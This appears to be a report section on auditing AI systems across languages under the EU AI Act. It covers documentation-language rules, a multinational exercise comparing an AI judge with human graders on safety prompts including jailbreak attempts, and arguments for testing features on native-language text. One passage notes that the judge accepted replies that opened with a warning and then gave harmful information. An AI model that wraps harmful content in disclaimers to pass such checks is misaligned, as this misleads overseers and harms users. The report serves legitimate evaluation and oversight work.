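Under Article 21 of the EU AI Act, national authorities can make a reasoned request for everything needed to show that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must supply it in a language the authority can easily understand. The member state chooses that language from the official languages of the EU institutions, which include Bulgarian and Croatian but not Serbian. A state could also choose English to save on translation, but its officials might then have to read in a second language.

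Authorities can't use this right yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act. According to the law firm Cooley, it entered into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed the deadlines for high-risk systems. Article 21 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by EU product-safety law.

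Article 21 doesn't mention feature descriptions. A provider that relied on them to show compliance would presumably have to supply them in the chosen language, but the article sets no standard for translations and does not require tests in that language. A Bulgarian authority could therefore receive an accurate translation of "violent content" along with a score measured only on English text. The article also gives authorities access to the system's automatic logs, if the provider controls them. Logs that include what Bulgarian users wrote would be more useful for finding where the description fails on Bulgarian text.

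Article 47 of the EU AI Act requires providers to translate their declaration of conformity, a formal statement that the system meets the rules, into a language that national authorities can easily understand. Under the amended Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation "in accessible language and machine-readable format", which could mean plain wording, a language their staff can read, or both. The amendments also allow the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to demand explanations of the systems it supervises and to appoint outside auditors, but the article on these powers doesn't specify a language.

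### Automated and human grading in ten languages

Vij and colleagues describe an exercise that compared automated grading with human grading. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led it, with partners from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. The full test had 699 prompts in each language, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaking (attempts to get round a model's safeguards). A third model judged whether each reply was acceptable, and people then judged the same replies.

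The judge and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9 per cent of cases in Japanese, 15.0 in Telugu, 10.6 in Mandarin, 8.9 in Farsi, 8.3 in French and 6.7 in Korean. In English, Malay, Kiswahili and Cantonese, they disagreed on at most 5 per cent. The amount of training text in each language can't fully explain these differences, since the judge disagreed with the annotators more often in French than in Kiswahili. The Cantonese test was probably easier because it covered only privacy and intellectual property. Jailbreaking caused the most disagreement in every non-English language where the teams tested it.

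The judge and the human annotator disagreed most often about replies that began with a warning but gave harmful information. In one example, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The reply explained what the test would require and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted it because it was factual and included a warning, while the annotator rejected it because it seemed to endorse the test.

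Some of the differences between languages may come from the annotators. Each institute annotated between one and three languages, usually with few reviewers and little cross-checking, so the Japanese annotators may have been stricter. The models are also old, since the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' web page about the exercise, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), first appeared in February 2025. Current judges may do better, but auditors would still need to check them in each language.

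Even a small rate of labelling errors matters when harmful text is rare. Suppose the regulator in Belgrade had a model decide which of the 1,000 posts were violent, and it was wrong about 5 per cent of them. It would correctly label 95 of the 100 violent posts, but it would also label 45 of the 900 harmless ones as violent. The feature would be active on only about 62 of these 140 posts. Its miss rate would appear to be 56 per cent instead of 35, because the regulator would count the mislabelled harmless posts as misses.

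### Whether to audit in the input language

Banerjee and colleagues recommend auditing explanations in the input language and treating English ones as summaries for communication. For feature descriptions, this could mean testing the feature on text in that language, writing the description in it, or both. The case for testing is much stronger. It is supported by Karne's miss rates and by the joint exercise, where over 80 per cent of the mismatches between annotators' verdicts on English and non-English replies came from real differences in content. Testing only in English would have missed those differences. There is no comparable evidence that writing a feature description in Serbian makes it more faithful.

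The main burden of testing is finding and paying qualified reviewers. Karne recruited native speakers through personal contacts and paid them $125 to $200 per batch of 200 sentence pairs. The two English reviewers agreed perfectly, but the Serbian reviewers agreed only moderately, so an audit in Serbian may need more reviewers per sentence than one in English. The reviewers don't need to understand SAEs. In the Belgrade example, they would only need to decide whether each post is violent, and a specialist who can't read Serbian could do the rest.

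Weaker scorers are less of a problem, because auditors can measure a miss rate without a scorer. They need one only to grade the description, which they can keep in English if the scorer works better in English.

Writing descriptions in each auditor's language would make them harder to compare. If the same feature had a Serbian label about fights between football fans and a Bulgarian one about domestic violence, two regulators might not realise they were discussing the same feature. Identifying features by layer and number would prevent this. Karne's "Olympic athletes" feature, for instance, is number 4327 at layer 40, whatever language its label is in. Regulators could also agree on one reference description and attach checked translations to it.

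They could also share a set of translated test sentences to make their miss rates comparable. But Vij and colleagues concluded that literal translations are not enough, because names, places and cultural references may need adapting. What counts as harmful also depends on local law. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese replies from the perspective of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, which made some prompts meant to test misuse invalid. A second set of sentences, written by local speakers, could cover slang and veiled threats that a translated set would miss.

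English explanations are still useful for forming hypotheses, as in the language-switching case, and they may be reliable enough when a decision depends on names or dates. In one of Banerjee and colleagues' examples, a model checked a Bengali claim that Rabindranath Tagore won the Nobel Prize in 1913. It cited the prize and the date in both its Bengali and English explanations, and masking them changed its answer both times. But fewer than 8 per cent of cases turned out this well. An auditor who can hire only one Serbian reader should probably have that person read posts the feature did not flag, rather than translate labels.
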